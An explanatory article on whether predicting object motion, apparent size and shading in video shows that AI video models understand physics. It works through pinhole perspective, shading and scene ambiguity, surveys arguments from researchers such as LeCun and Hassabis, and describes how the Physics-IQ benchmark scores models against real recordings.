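# Predicting object motion, apparent size and shading in video as a test of physical understanding in AI

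## What changes in the image when an object moves

Video prediction is the task of predicting how a video will continue from what it has shown so far. Researchers use it, among other things, to test whether video models, which are AI systems that generate or continue video, have learned anything about the physical world. When an object moves in front of a camera, its place in the frame changes, and so do its apparent size (the size of its image) and the light and dark on its surface. Geometry, mechanics and optics determine how these changes are related. A model that predicts them correctly in unfamiliar scenes may have formed a world model, an internal representation from which it can predict how a scene will change, including in response to actions. It may also have used a simpler method, such as imitating similar footage, and much of the research tries to distinguish between these two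 explanations.

The rules themselves are much older than AI, and a reader can check most of them with a pocket calculator.

### The pinhole camera

A sheet of white paper in a lit room shows no picture, because every point on it receives light from everything in the room at once. Put a wall with a tiny hole in front of the paper and each point receives a single ray from a single direction. An image appears, upside down. The textbook chapter *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective* builds the geometry of cameras on this arrangement. Place the hole at the origin and measure X to the right, Y downwards and Z straight ahead along the camera's viewing direction. To get rid of the inversion, imagine the picture on a plane the same distance in front of the hole, where it comes out upright. That distance is the focal length, f. The ray from a point in the scene to the hole makes two similar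 triangles, one out in the scene and one reaching only to the image plane, and their sides stand in the same ratio:

x = fX/Z and y = fY/Z

A point's position in the image is its sideways or vertical position divided by its depth Z and multiplied by the focal length f. The difference between the image positions of the top and bottom of an upright object of height H is its apparent height, h = fH/Z. At twice the depth, the image is half as high. If f is in pixels, image positions and heights are too. A real lens gathers far more light than a pinhole but has, to a first approximation, the same perspective.

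Depth in these formulas means Z, the distance along the viewing direction, not the length of the ray. If a level camera is 1.5 m above the floor, a spot on the floor 2 m ahead of it has a depth of 2 m but is 2.5 m from the lens.

### A ball rolling away

Suppose a football 0.22 m across is on a flat floor, straight ahead of a level camera. The camera is 1.5 m above the floor and has a focal length of 1000 pixels. Because the camera is level, the horizon runs through the middle of the image, and a floor point at a depth of Z metres lies 1000 × 1.5/Z pixels below the horizon.

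| Depth of the ball | Width of its image | Floor point under the ball, below the horizon | Width divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 110 pixels | 750 pixels | 0.147 |
| 3 m | 73 pixels | 500 pixels | 0.147 |
| 4 m | 55 pixels | 375 pixels | 0.147 |

Between 2 m and 3 m both measurements shrink to two thirds, and by 4 m they are half their values at 2 m. The constant in the last column is the ball's size divided by the camera's height, 0.22/1.5. Another textbook chapter, *Single-view Geometry*, gives the general rule that, for a level camera, the image height of an object standing on the ground divided by the distance from its base to the horizon equals the object's real height divided by the camera's height. An object as tall as the camera is high therefore reaches the horizon wherever it stands. By the same rule, if a ball in a predicted video moves up towards the horizon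 without shrinking, or shrinks while staying at the same height in the image, either its real size has changed or it has left the floor.

A prediction can respect this coupling and still be wrong. Suppose the ball rolls at a steady metre per second, so that the rows of the table are one second apart, and a crude predictor extends the pixel trend from the first two rows. It subtracts another 250 pixels from the distance to the horizon and another 37 from the width, leaving 250 and 37. These values are consistent with each other, but they describe a ball at 6 m, when the real one is at 4 m. A second later, the same predictor puts the ball on the horizon with no width. Because the ball's steady motion does not look steady in the image, getting the next frame right takes some grasp of both the perspective and the motion.

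Measuring motion in pixels can also give the wrong result when an object's distance from the camera changes. An object falling from rest covers four times the distance in twice the time. In *PhysQ2QBench*, a set of physics tests for video models, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a ball that drifts away from the camera as it falls, from a relative depth of 1.10 at the first measurement to 1.20 at the second. The true ratio of distances is still 4, but the ratio in the image is 4 × 1.10/1.20, or about 3.67. Someone who measured only pixels would wrongly report a violation of the law of free fall.

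The table gives the width of the ball's image because its height is not exactly inversely proportional to depth. A flat image plane stretches the image of a sphere that lies away from the centre of the view, so its outline is an ellipse, longer in the direction pointing away from the centre. The same effect, which is not a lens defect, broadens the faces at the edge of a wide-angle group photograph. At 2 m the ball lies some 35 degrees below the viewing direction, and its outline is about 134 pixels high and 110 wide. At 3 m and 4 m the heights are about 81 and 58. Width times depth stays at 220 throughout, while height times depth falls from 268 to 233, even though the ball itself does not change. *Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (Wu, Pi and colleagues, 2026) scores generated videos partly by whether apparent height times depth stays constant for a rigid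 object. This rule holds for an upright object that does not turn, filmed with a fixed zoom, and for a ball it is a good approximation near the middle of the frame.

### Light on a moving surface

Shading is the variation in brightness across a surface caused by its angle to the light. Matte materials such as chalk or paper are usually described by Lambert's rule, from 1760, in which brightness is proportional to the surface's reflectance (the share of light it sends back) times the cosine of the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction to the light. The cosine appears because tilting a surface spreads the same light over a larger area. A beam that strikes a surface head-on lights a patch as wide as itself. If the surface is tilted by 60 degrees, the beam covers a patch twice as long, so each square centimetre gets half the light, and at 90 degrees the surface gets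 none.

Nayar (2025), in *Radiometry and Reflectance*, gives the full formula for a small lamp of intensity J at distance r:

L = (ρ/π) × (J/r²) × cos θ

Here L is the brightness of the surface, ρ its reflectance and θ the angle to the lamp. The camera's position does not appear in the rule because a matte surface is equally bright from every side. The rule is an idealisation, and rough materials like plaster and clay look flatter than it predicts. The full moon, for example, looks more like a disc than a shaded ball.

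How an object's shading changes as it moves depends on where the light is. The sun is so far away that its distance and direction are nearly the same everywhere in a scene. If a matte ball slides across a sunlit yard without turning, each point on it keeps the same angle to the sun and so the same brightness. If a ball of a single colour rolls, each point on its surface brightens and darkens as it goes round, but the overall pattern stays the same, with the bright side towards the sun. The shading on a turning box does change, because each face turns towards the light or away from it. Even the sliding ball changes slightly, because nearby surfaces reflect light onto it, as when a red wall makes a white ball look a little pink.

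A surface also does not darken merely because it is farther from the camera. *Light and physics*, from the same textbook as the pinhole chapter, gives the example of a blank white wall, which fills less of the view as the viewer steps back but gets no dimmer. In Nayar's derivation, two effects cancel as the distance grows: each pixel takes in a larger patch of the surface, while the lens catches less of the light from each point in the patch. The inverse-square law applies to a different quantity, the amount of light a small lamp delivers to the wall. Fog and haze do change how distant things look. A simple lens also dims the image away from its centre, by the fourth power of the cosine of the angle from the viewing direction, which would leave the ball at 2 m with less than half the brightness it would have in mid-frame. Compound lenses are designed to remove most of this dimming.

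Indoors, with a lamp close by, motion changes the shading a good deal. If a small lamp hangs 2 m above the ball and the ball moves 2 m sideways, its distance from the lamp rises from 2 m to about 2.83 m. The square of the distance doubles, so the point of the ball that faces the lamp receives half the light it did before. The direction to the lamp also turns by 45 degrees, so the brightest spot moves from the top of the ball towards the lamp by the same angle. The top now gets about 35 per cent of the light it had, because the light is half as strong and arrives at a 45-degree slant. With the camera at a depth of 3 m and the ball moving across the view, the brightest spot shifts by about 26 pixels within the ball's 73-pixel-wide image. A video in which the ball slides out from under the lamp with its shading unchanged is wrong, though the same shading would be right under the sun. Because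 shading depends so directly on the light, a plain sphere can serve as a light probe, an object whose shading shows an observer the direction and colour of the light.

A cast shadow is the dark region that an object makes on another surface by blocking light. Because light travels in straight lines, the shadow's length can be calculated from the positions of the light and the object. Under the sun, an upright rod casts a shadow of the same length anywhere on a level floor. Under a lamp, the length depends on where the rod stands. Cui and colleagues use the relation s/d = H/(H_L − H), where s is the length of the shadow, d is the distance from the rod's foot to the point beneath the lamp, H is the rod's height and H_L is the lamp's height. If a rod is 0.22 m tall and the lamp is 2 m above the level of its tip, the shadow is 0.22 m long when the rod stands 2 m to the side, 0.44 m long at 4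 m, and absent when the rod is directly under the lamp. An object resting on the floor touches its shadow, so a gap between them is a sign that the object is in the air.

Highlights, the bright spots on shiny objects, follow the mirror rule rather than Lambert's. On a polished ball, the highlight sits where the surface faces halfway between the directions to the light and the camera, so it shifts when either direction changes. If a shiny version of the football slides from 2 m to 4 m with the sun directly behind the camera, the matte part of its shading stays put while the highlight moves about 8 degrees round the ball. For most materials, the highlight keeps the colour of the light, while the matte part also takes on the colour of the object.

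### One image, many scenes

Inferring the scene from an image is much harder than predicting the image from the scene, and in general there is no unique answer. Kersten (1997), in *Inverse 3-D graphics*, treats seeing as a decoding problem in which any single source of information in the image usually has more than one possible cause. *Single-view Geometry* illustrates this with a picture that most people would take for a man in a field. A painting laid out on the ground or a set of objects floating in the air would produce exactly the same image from that viewpoint.

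The width of an object's image depends on both its size and its distance, so width alone can't determine either. A ball 0.22 m across at 2 m has an image 110 pixels wide, and so does a 0.11 m ball at 1 m or a 0.44 m ball at 4 m. Film-makers use this to make an actor look hobbit-sized by placing them far behind another actor. The floor helps to tell the balls apart if the camera's height is known. With the camera 1.5 m up, the 0.11 m ball at 1 m would have to hang 0.75 m above the ground to appear in the same place in the frame as the 0.22 m ball on the floor at 2 m. But if the camera's height is unknown, geometry alone can't distinguish a room from an exact scale model of it. Doubling every length, so that a 0.44 m ball lies 4 m from a camera 3 m up, produces an identical image.

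In video, the same ambiguity arises between an object that grows and one that approaches. If the image of a football widens from 55 to 110 pixels, the ball may have rolled from 4 m away to 2 m, or it may have stayed at 4 m and doubled in size. The two cases differ in where the ball touches the floor. The contact point of the approaching ball drops from 375 to 750 pixels below the horizon, while that of the growing ball stays at 375. Zooming in from a focal length of 1000 pixels to 2000 would change the ball's width and contact point just as the approach does, but it would also enlarge everything else in the frame. Wu and colleagues report generated videos in which rigid objects expand or contract, which they call "volume breathing", and videos in which motion does not match the perspective of the ground, which they call "skating".

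The light that reaches the camera from a matte surface is its reflectance multiplied by the illumination, so a paint that returns 80 per cent of the light under a dim lamp looks the same as one that returns 40 per cent under a lamp twice as strong. In *The perception of shading and reflectance*, Adelson and Pentland (1996) point out that the image alone doesn't allow an observer to separate the two, so any method of doing so "must make assumptions about regularities in the natural world". They give the example of a theatre workshop that has to build a scene matching a picture of grey parallelograms. The painter can paint it all on a flat sheet, for $193. The lighting designer can project nine custom spotlights onto a white sheet, for $278, and the metal-worker can bend plain metal into odd shapes that give the right picture from a single viewpoint, for $155. A supervisor who combines the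 trades paints a few stripes and makes two simple folds, for $47, and this is also what people see when they look at the picture. Adelson and Pentland admit that they chose the prices to produce this result. All four constructions reproduce the picture, and only prior assumptions about what is common in the world favour the cheapest one.

Motion removes part of this ambiguity. When the ball rolls, a dark patch of paint moves with the surface, while a dark patch of shading stays on the side away from the light. This difference is visible in a few frames of video but not in a single photograph.

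### What a video model takes in and how it makes frames

A present-day video model is a large neural network trained on many videos. A typical one has neither the pinhole formula nor Lambert's rule built in, so any behavior that matches them was learned from the videos. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes video generators as predicting what is "statistically most plausible to look right next", without a clearly defined model of the world that they keep up to date. This is a fair description of the training goal, but it leaves open whether a network trained toward that goal for long enough develops something like an internal world model.

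Most current systems work by diffusion. Runway, which sells such a system, describes the procedure in its explainer *How AI video generation works*. In training, the network learns to turn noise back into a coherent scene. To make a new video, it starts from noise and removes it step by step until clear pictures emerge, guided by an encoded form of the user's request. A transformer tracks how each frame relates to the frames around it, since without this a frame could be sharp but unrelated to the one before.

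Many of these models produce all the frames of a clip together, so the end of a clip can influence its beginning, which is odd for a prediction. The method is also slow. *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (2024) gives 219 seconds for a clip of 128 frames. A model can instead generate video in order, basing each stretch on those before it. The same paper converts a whole-clip model into a sequential one, CausVid, which starts producing video after 1.3 seconds and then runs at 9.4 frames per second, so 128 frames take about 15 seconds. But when a model works in order, errors in earlier frames carry over into later ones. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* describes clips of a runner that start out lifelike and end with legs flailing in unnatural directions. CausVid's developers tried to limit this problem by using a whole-clip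 model to train the sequential one.

The input also varies between models, and it determines how much a tester can fairly demand. Some models take only text. A request for a ball rolling away across a floor doesn't specify the ball's size and speed, the camera or the lamp, so the tester can check only whether the result is consistent with itself and with general laws. Other models start from an image, usually with text. Cui and colleagues supply a first frame and a prompt that asks for a fixed camera. One frame shows the layout and much of the lighting but not the motion, since a photograph of the football at 2 m looks the same whether the ball is at rest or rolling in either direction.

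Motion can also be estimated from several frames. If a ball's image is 110 pixels wide in one frame and 73 in the next, and the ball keeps its speed, the image will be 55 pixels wide after another equal interval. This is because depth is proportional to one divided by the width, so that reciprocal rises in equal steps. The calculation does not require the ball's real size or distance. A toy ball half as large, half as far away and rolling half as fast produces the same three widths, so a model could predict them all correctly without representing the scale of the scene.

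## Why frame prediction is proposed as a test of understanding

The next image of the rolling football depends on the ball's distance, speed and shape, and on where the light comes from. A frame contains none of these quantities, only brightness values that many different scenes could have produced. A model can use only the earlier frames and whatever it retained from training to predict the next one. If it predicts reliably in scenes unlike those in its training data, it must have inferred these quantities, or something that serves the same purpose in prediction.

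The phrase "something that does the same work" is a concession, because a model can predict the football's width from its earlier widths alone, without representing any distance in metres. But the rule it needs for this holds for any object that recedes at a steady speed, whatever camera films it, so a defender of the argument can reasonably count it as a piece of physical knowledge.

The argument for this test depends on the predictions being reliable and the scenes being new. If a tester shows only scenes that resemble the training videos, a model can copy how the most similar video continued. Copying alone would require many examples, though. Ten values each for a ball's size, depth, speed, direction and lamp position make 100,000 possible clips of one ball on one floor, while the rules of perspective and shading cover them all in a few lines. A network can interpolate between clips it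 has seen, so it needs far fewer than 100,000, and a good test has to measure how much a scene can differ from those clips before the predictions fail.

### From next-frame prediction to world simulators

The idea is about as old as the use of neural networks to predict video frames. In *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) trained a network on sports videos to predict the next frame from the previous four. They were interested mainly in what the network would learn by doing this. Unlabelled video is almost unlimited, and they reasoned that predicting it well requires accurate internal representations. They left testing those representations to later work.

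*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Structure using Predictive Generative Networks* (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2015) states that "successful prediction fundamentally requires a robust internal model of the world". Its test used videos of computer-generated faces turning about a vertical axis, each at its own speed. The network received five frames and had to predict the sixth, with no information about angles or speeds. The researchers then used a simple regression to estimate each face's starting angle and speed from the network's internal activity. The R² was 0.994 for angle and 0.986 for speed, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.943 and 0.927 for a network of the same design that only had to reproduce the last frame of its input.

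Prediction made the hidden quantities only slightly easier to recover than copying did. Lotter and colleagues could also decode them fairly well from an untrained network with random weights. A high decoding score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to make the prediction. The same team later decoded the pose of rendered objects from a different predictor, and found that its representations helped with recognising objects from fewer example views (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2016, *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*).

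By 2024, generated video had become a product in its own right, and developers were making larger claims for their models. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI's technical report on its video model Sora, calls scaling up such models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". OpenAI had built in no rules about objects or three-dimensional space, but people and scenery in Sora's videos moved consistently as the camera turned, and things often persisted while hidden. OpenAI called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale". It supported its claims with sample clips and reported no error rates. It also acknowledged that Sora failed with shattering glass, did not always change food when someone ate it, and sometimes made objects appear from nowhere. Another OpenAI page described Sora as a foundation for models that can "understand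 and simulate the real world".

Sora is a diffusion model, so it was trained to remove noise rather than to predict the next frame. The argument still applies, because restoring the noisy end of a clip so that it fits the beginning requires much the same information as continuing the clip.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, defends a more modest version in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. To the extent that the company's model Veo 3 can predict the next frames coherently, he says, "that is a form of understanding". He means intuitive physics, a child's everyday expectations about objects, rather than a physicist's command of the equations. Hassabis used to write physics and graphics engines for games, and he is most impressed that a model can learn from video how light, materials and liquids behave, because that behavior is so hard to program by hand.

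*Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, by Motamed, Culp and colleagues, sets out the supporters' case before testing it. Supporters argue that it is hard to predict the next frame without knowing how objects travel, that they fall down and not up, or how a glass of water changes colour when someone pours in juice. Language models train on an equally simple task, predicting the next piece of text, and this has been enough to produce impressive text understanding. Brains also constantly predict their sensory input. Supporters conclude that "successful prediction signals successful understanding". The comparison with language shows that a simple prediction task can teach a model a great deal, but not that it has done so in any particular video model.

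### Good predictions without understanding

Almost any method predicts well over a short enough interval. Mathieu and colleagues compared their networks with two simple methods: repeating the last frame, and using optical flow, which measures how each pixel has been moving and shifts it to match. They scored closeness to the true frame in decibels, where higher is better, and counted only the moving parts of the picture. Repeating the last frame scored 28.6, better than the 27.6 of their network trained on squared pixel error. Their best network scored 32.0, but optical flow reached 31.6 without representing objects, depths or light sources. When whole images were scored, including the background, repeating the last frame beat every network on the first predicted frame.

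When frames are close together, extending the pixel trend predicts the football's width almost exactly. At 25 frames per second, a ball that starts 2 m from the camera and moves away at 1 metre per second is 110, 107.84 and 105.77 pixels wide in three successive frames. Extending the trend from the first two gives 105.69 for the third, an error of less than a tenth of a pixel. With frames one second apart, the same method gave 37 pixels when the right answer was 55. A test of physical knowledge therefore has to use predictions further ahead in time.

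Trends fail when a model predicts further ahead, but it can still do well by imitating familiar footage. Motamed and colleagues report that sceptics think a model can make realistic video just by reproducing common patterns from its training data. In the team's early trials, one model, Lumiere, turned a red pool table green as soon as its video began, which they attributed to how common green tables are. They also found no significant correlation between how realistic a model's videos looked and how well they matched real events. Similarly, when Lotter and colleagues rewarded their network for realism as well as accuracy in 2015, its mistakes were often convincing faces that seemed to belong to a slightly different person. *Thinking in Video* (2026) raises the possibility that recent generators also produce convincing continuations from memorised appearances.

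After Sora's release, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta and Mathieu's co-author on the 2015 paper, wrote that the space of plausible videos is very large and that a generator "merely needs to produce *one* sample to succeed". The blog of VIVE, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, reproduced his post. His point applies most to models that work from text alone, and a test that supplies the opening frames rules out many of the otherwise plausible videos.

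Sometimes the disagreement is mostly about the word "understanding". Semafor's *DeepMind's new AI Genie 3 could change physics modeling* (2025) reports that Genie 3, which generates worlds that users can move through, predicts how water behaves fairly accurately from patterns in footage but "doesn't actually understand physics". Hassabis calls similar predictions by Veo 3 a form of understanding. But every learner works from patterns, and the laws of perspective are patterns too. The important difference is between learning patterns in how things look and learning patterns in the motion and light that produce those appearances, and it should show when the scene is unfamiliar.

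### Bad predictions despite understanding

Someone watching a ball roll can tell roughly where it will be in a second and put out a foot to stop it, but hardly anyone could paint the video frame showing it there. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the internal knowledge behind a capacity, from performance, which is observable behavior. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, used it to ask when a machine's strange failures reflect a missing capacity and when they are only superficial.

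A video model's measured score can fall well below what it can do. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction for each of 62 tasks, ranging from buoyancy to mazes, and ran each task twelve times. They take any success in twelve attempts as a sign of ability, and a rate close to 100 per cent as a sign of reliability. In a separate test on completing symmetrical patterns, the success rates for the best and worst wordings of the instruction differed by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and by 64 for random patterns. Because the model was the same throughout, they treat a measured score as a lower bound on its ability.

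Counting a model as successful if any of its ten attempts works is reasonable for a maze, which a random path will rarely solve. On five-by-five mazes, Veo 3 succeeded 78 per cent of the time by this standard, against 14 per cent for its predecessor, Veo 2. The standard is far too generous for a ball that can go either left or right, because a model that guesses will be right at least once in ten attempts 99.9 per cent of the time. A success may also come from another part of the system. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each instruction, and the team thinks this component probably solved the Sudoku puzzles, but they checked that a language model alone couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the image.

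In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) also studied Veo 3. They found promising coherence over short spans but weaknesses in long-range causal reasoning and under strict geometric constraints, and judged such models "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. This is compatible with the Google result, since a model can have an ability and use it only occasionally. But inferring understanding from prediction requires the predictions to be reliable, so occasional success is not enough.

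If testers attribute every failure to performance rather than poor understanding, no result can count against a model. Controls help separate the two. Suppose a model shrinks a receding ball too slowly under every wording a tester tries, but draws it at the right size when the tester asks for a still scene with the ball at 4 m. Neither the wording nor a lack of drawing skill explains the failure, so a poor grasp of how size changes with distance is a more likely cause.

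### The objection that pixels are unpredictable

LeCun thinks pixels are the wrong thing to predict. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that he had spent about ten years trying to predict them and essentially failing. His example is a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall when the hand lets go, but not in which direction, let alone the value of every pixel in the next frame. He argues that training a system to predict such details means training it to do something impossible.

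Suppose a pixel will be white (1) or black (0) with equal chance, depending on which way the pen falls. A guess of 1 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, or 0.5 on average. A guess of 0.5, which is grey, always has a squared error of 0.25. Training on squared error therefore favours a faint smear in both places over a sharp pen in either, although no real frame looks like that. Mathieu and colleagues gave this explanation for the blur in next-frame predictions. They reduced the blur by adding a second network trained to distinguish predicted frames from real ones, since an average of two futures is easy to distinguish from a real frame. LeCun (2026), in a set of lecture slides titled *World Models*, still cites their paper as evidence that pixel prediction is blurry.

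His alternative is latent prediction, in which a network predicts an abstract representation of the coming frames instead of their pixels. The network can then leave out whatever it cannot predict. Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* (2025) describes one such system, V-JEPA, which registers "surprise" at unphysical events. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which latent prediction was more robust than prediction of the raw input when observations were unpredictable. But latent prediction can also fail through what *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes as collapse, in which a network gives all inputs nearly the same representation, making its predictions trivially correct and useless.

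Latent prediction also has a drawback for studying shading, because the network may discard shading it could have predicted. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) lists texture and lighting among the details that pixel prediction wastes capacity on, since they may not matter for reasoning or action. But a detail that a task doesn't require can still be predictable. Although a robot can pick up a ball without knowing where the lamp is, the moving ball's shading follows from its path if the lamp is fixed.

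LeCun objects mainly to how models are trained. The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* quotes him calling pixel generation "wasteful and doomed to failure" as a way to model the world for action, while Futurism's *Sora Not Sorry* adds that he sees nothing wrong with it for making videos. If he is right, models trained on pixels should do badly in physical tests. But this objection does not show that a model which did well would lack understanding. To argue that, he needs his other point, that a single plausible sample is enough to impress.

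Testers can allow for the unpredictable part by letting a model generate several futures. *Hierarchical Long-term Video Prediction without Supervision* (2018) credits early methods for this to Babaeizadeh and colleagues and to Denton and Fergus. Diffusion models can do it by starting from different noise each time. In a hundred continuations of the pen video, the pen should fall every time but in many directions, whereas a ball rolling across a clear floor should do nearly the same thing each time. When Lotter and colleagues fed random numbers into a version of their face network, the predicted frames also hardly differed, possibly, they thought, because the earlier frames already determined the answer. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) agrees that a predictive model should represent multiple predictions, but objects that a generative one must still produce every detail. Scoring all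 the samples, not just the best, does at least make the test harder to pass by luck.

Another way around the problem is to score only the object. Mathieu and colleagues partly did this by scoring only the moving areas. A tester can go further and use a mask, the set of pixels in a frame that belong to one object, to reduce the ball to a few numbers, such as its position, width and direction of shading. The texture of the carpet then doesn't affect the score. But the tester has to decide in advance what to measure, and may not notice that the shadow stays behind when the ball moves correctly.

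### Three criteria for reading the evidence

Predictions should hold out of distribution, meaning outside the range of cases in the training data. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model that has learned the true law should handle small variations and extrapolate correctly to scenarios it has not seen. To test this kind of generalization, Motamed and colleagues filmed a chain of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Outsiders seldom know what commercial models were trained on, so they have to guess how new a scene is. A scene can also look odd even though the objects in it move in a familiar way.

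Predictions should change correctly when someone alters the scene. LeCun's 2026 slides define a world model as a causal model that takes an observation and an intervention and predicts the outcome. If the football rolls twice as fast, its widths at one-second intervals should be 110, 55 and 37 pixels instead of 110, 73 and 55. Moving the lamp should change the shading and the shadow but not the path. Repainting a plain ball should not change the path either, but a model that relies on resemblance might well get this wrong if the new colour makes the ball look like one that usually bounces.

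Finally, the predicted position, size and shading should all follow from one inferred motion. Suppose a small lamp hangs 2 m above the football's starting point, and the ball rolls straight away from the camera at 1 m per second.

| Time | Depth | Floor point below the horizon | Width | Light on the point facing the lamp | Tilt of that point towards the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2 m | 750 pixels | 110 pixels | 100% | 0° |
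| 1 s | 3 m | 500 pixels | 73 pixels | 80% | 27° |
| 2 s | 4 m | 375 pixels | 55 pixels | 50% | 45° |

Once the camera, the ball's size and the lamp are fixed, the depth determines everything to its right in the table. A model that imitated each change separately might get each one roughly right, but its predictions would be unlikely to fit the same depth. After two seconds, for example, the floor point might fit a depth of 4 m, the width 3.5 m and the shading still 2 m. If all three fit the same depth in many unfamiliar scenes, the simplest explanation is that the model uses a single internal estimate of the motion. That estimate can be wrong, as it was for the crude predictor that put the ball at 6 m.

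## Comparing predicted video with a recording of the real event

The simplest way to check a video model's prediction is to film a real event, give the model the beginning of the recording, and compare its continuation with the rest, which serves as the reference video. This method doesn't require equations for the event, so it works for splashing water or smeared paint as well as for a rolling ball.

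### How Physics-IQ works

Motamed and colleagues built Physics-IQ, a widely used test of this kind. They set up 66 experiments, ran each twice under the same conditions, and filmed both runs from three fixed viewpoints, which gave them 396 eight-second videos. Thirty-eight of the experiments concern solid mechanics, 15 fluid dynamics, 8 optics, 3 thermodynamics and 2 magnetism. In one experiment a kettlebell drops onto a pillow, and in another a sheet of paper does. They filmed real objects because most earlier tests used simulated scenes, and a model trained on natural video might do badly on those just because they look artificial.

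The researchers cut each video after three seconds. Models that accept video receive as much of those three seconds as they can process, while the others receive only the last frame before the cut. The researchers chose this frame by hand so that the event is under way but its outcome is not yet clear. In the domino experiment, for example, the first domino has tipped but has not yet touched the second. Most models also receive a written description of the scene that doesn't reveal the outcome. Each model then generates five seconds of video, which the researchers compare with the remaining five seconds of the recording.

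A program marks every pixel whose brightness changes by more than a set amount, producing a motion mask for both the real and the generated video. Unlike an object mask, a motion mask includes anything that changes, such as a shadow moving across the floor. Three of the four measures compare these masks by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

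| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Spatial IoU | All the places where anything moved at any time |
| Spatiotemporal IoU | The places where something moved, frame by frame |
| Weighted spatial IoU | The places where something moved and how much of the time |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | The brightness and colour of every pixel |

A motion mask shows where pixels changed but not in which direction anything moved. In one experiment a teapot turns clockwise in front of a mirror, so its reflection turns anticlockwise. If a model's predicted video showed both turning the same way, its motion mask would still cover much the same pixels as the real video's, and its scores on the three overlap measures would drop only slightly.

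### What an overlap score rewards

An overlap score falls by very different amounts for different errors. Suppose the true image of a ball is a disc, and a model draws it in the right place at 80 per cent of its diameter. The smaller disc lies wholly inside the larger one, so the IoU is the ratio of their areas, 0.8² = 0.64. If the disc instead has the right size but its centre is off by one radius, r, the two discs share an area of (2π/3 − √3/2)r², about 1.23r², and together cover about 5.05r², so the IoU is only 0.24.

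A small timing error can cause this much displacement. If the football from the earlier examples rolls sideways at 1 m per second, 3 m from the camera, its image is 73 pixels wide and moves 333 pixels a second. It covers its own radius in 0.11 seconds, less than three frames of film. A model that shows the ball that late scores lower than one that draws it a fifth too small, even though the smaller image would correspond to a distance of 3.75 m instead of 3 m. At twice the delay the overlap is zero, and it stays zero for any longer delay.

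Spatial IoU hardly changes with such a delay, because it merges all the frames. If the real ball crosses 1000 pixels in three seconds and the predicted one starts in the same place but ends 37 pixels short, the strips they sweep out still have an IoU of about 0.97. IoU also depends on the size of the moving region. A displacement of 37 pixels gives an IoU of 0.24 for the football but 0.88 for a disc ten times as wide, so a spreading pool of liquid is easier to match than a small, fast ball.

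### Using a second take as the ceiling

Two recordings of the same experiment don't match perfectly, because friction and the exact release of an object vary slightly. Motamed and colleagues compared two takes of each experiment and measured an average spatial IoU of 0.678, a spatiotemporal IoU of 0.535 and a weighted spatial IoU of 0.577. They treat these values as the most one could reasonably expect of a model. To get the Physics-IQ score, they divide the model's average on each overlap measure by the corresponding value, average the three ratios, and subtract the amount by which the model's pixel error exceeds that of the second take. A score of 100 means the predictions match the first take as closely as the second take does.

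Subtracting the pixel error changes the score little. The pixel error between two takes was 0.002, and the worst of the original models had an error of 0.030, so that model lost only 2.8 points out of 100 for pixel error. If a predicted ball rolled along the right path with the wrong shading, the video would lose very little, because the mistake would show up mainly in the pixel error.

### The original results

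The team tested eight versions of six models. The last column of the table comes from a separate test of realism. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model (one that takes images or video and answers in words), was given a real and a generated video of the same experiment and had to pick out the generated one. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so a low figure means the videos look realistic.

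| Model | Input | Physics-IQ score | Generated video identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | up to 3 seconds | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere | up to 3 seconds | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | one frame | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| VideoPoet | one frame | 20.3 | 85.4% |
| Lumiere | one frame | 19.0 | 79.8% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | one frame | 14.8 | 81.3% |
| Pika 1.0 | one frame | 13.0 | 80.5% |
| Sora | one frame | 10.0 | 55.6% |

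VideoPoet and Lumiere both scored higher when given several frames than when given one. Runway Gen 3, which was given only one, nearly matched the best model on where things moved (0.201 against 0.204) but fell well behind when timing also counted (0.115 against 0.164).

Motamed and colleagues consider none of the five areas solved, including optics. The optics result is weak evidence about shading, because the eight experiments mix shadows with reflections and the overlap measures record only where light changed. On the web page for *Do generative video models learn physical principles from watching videos?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) add that models tended to do better with fluids than with solids. VideoPoet could show paint being smeared across glass but not a ball being dropped into a crate, and Runway Gen 3 could show red liquid being poured over a rubber duck but not a tangerine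 being cut. Part of this gap may come from the measure, since liquids often fill a larger region.

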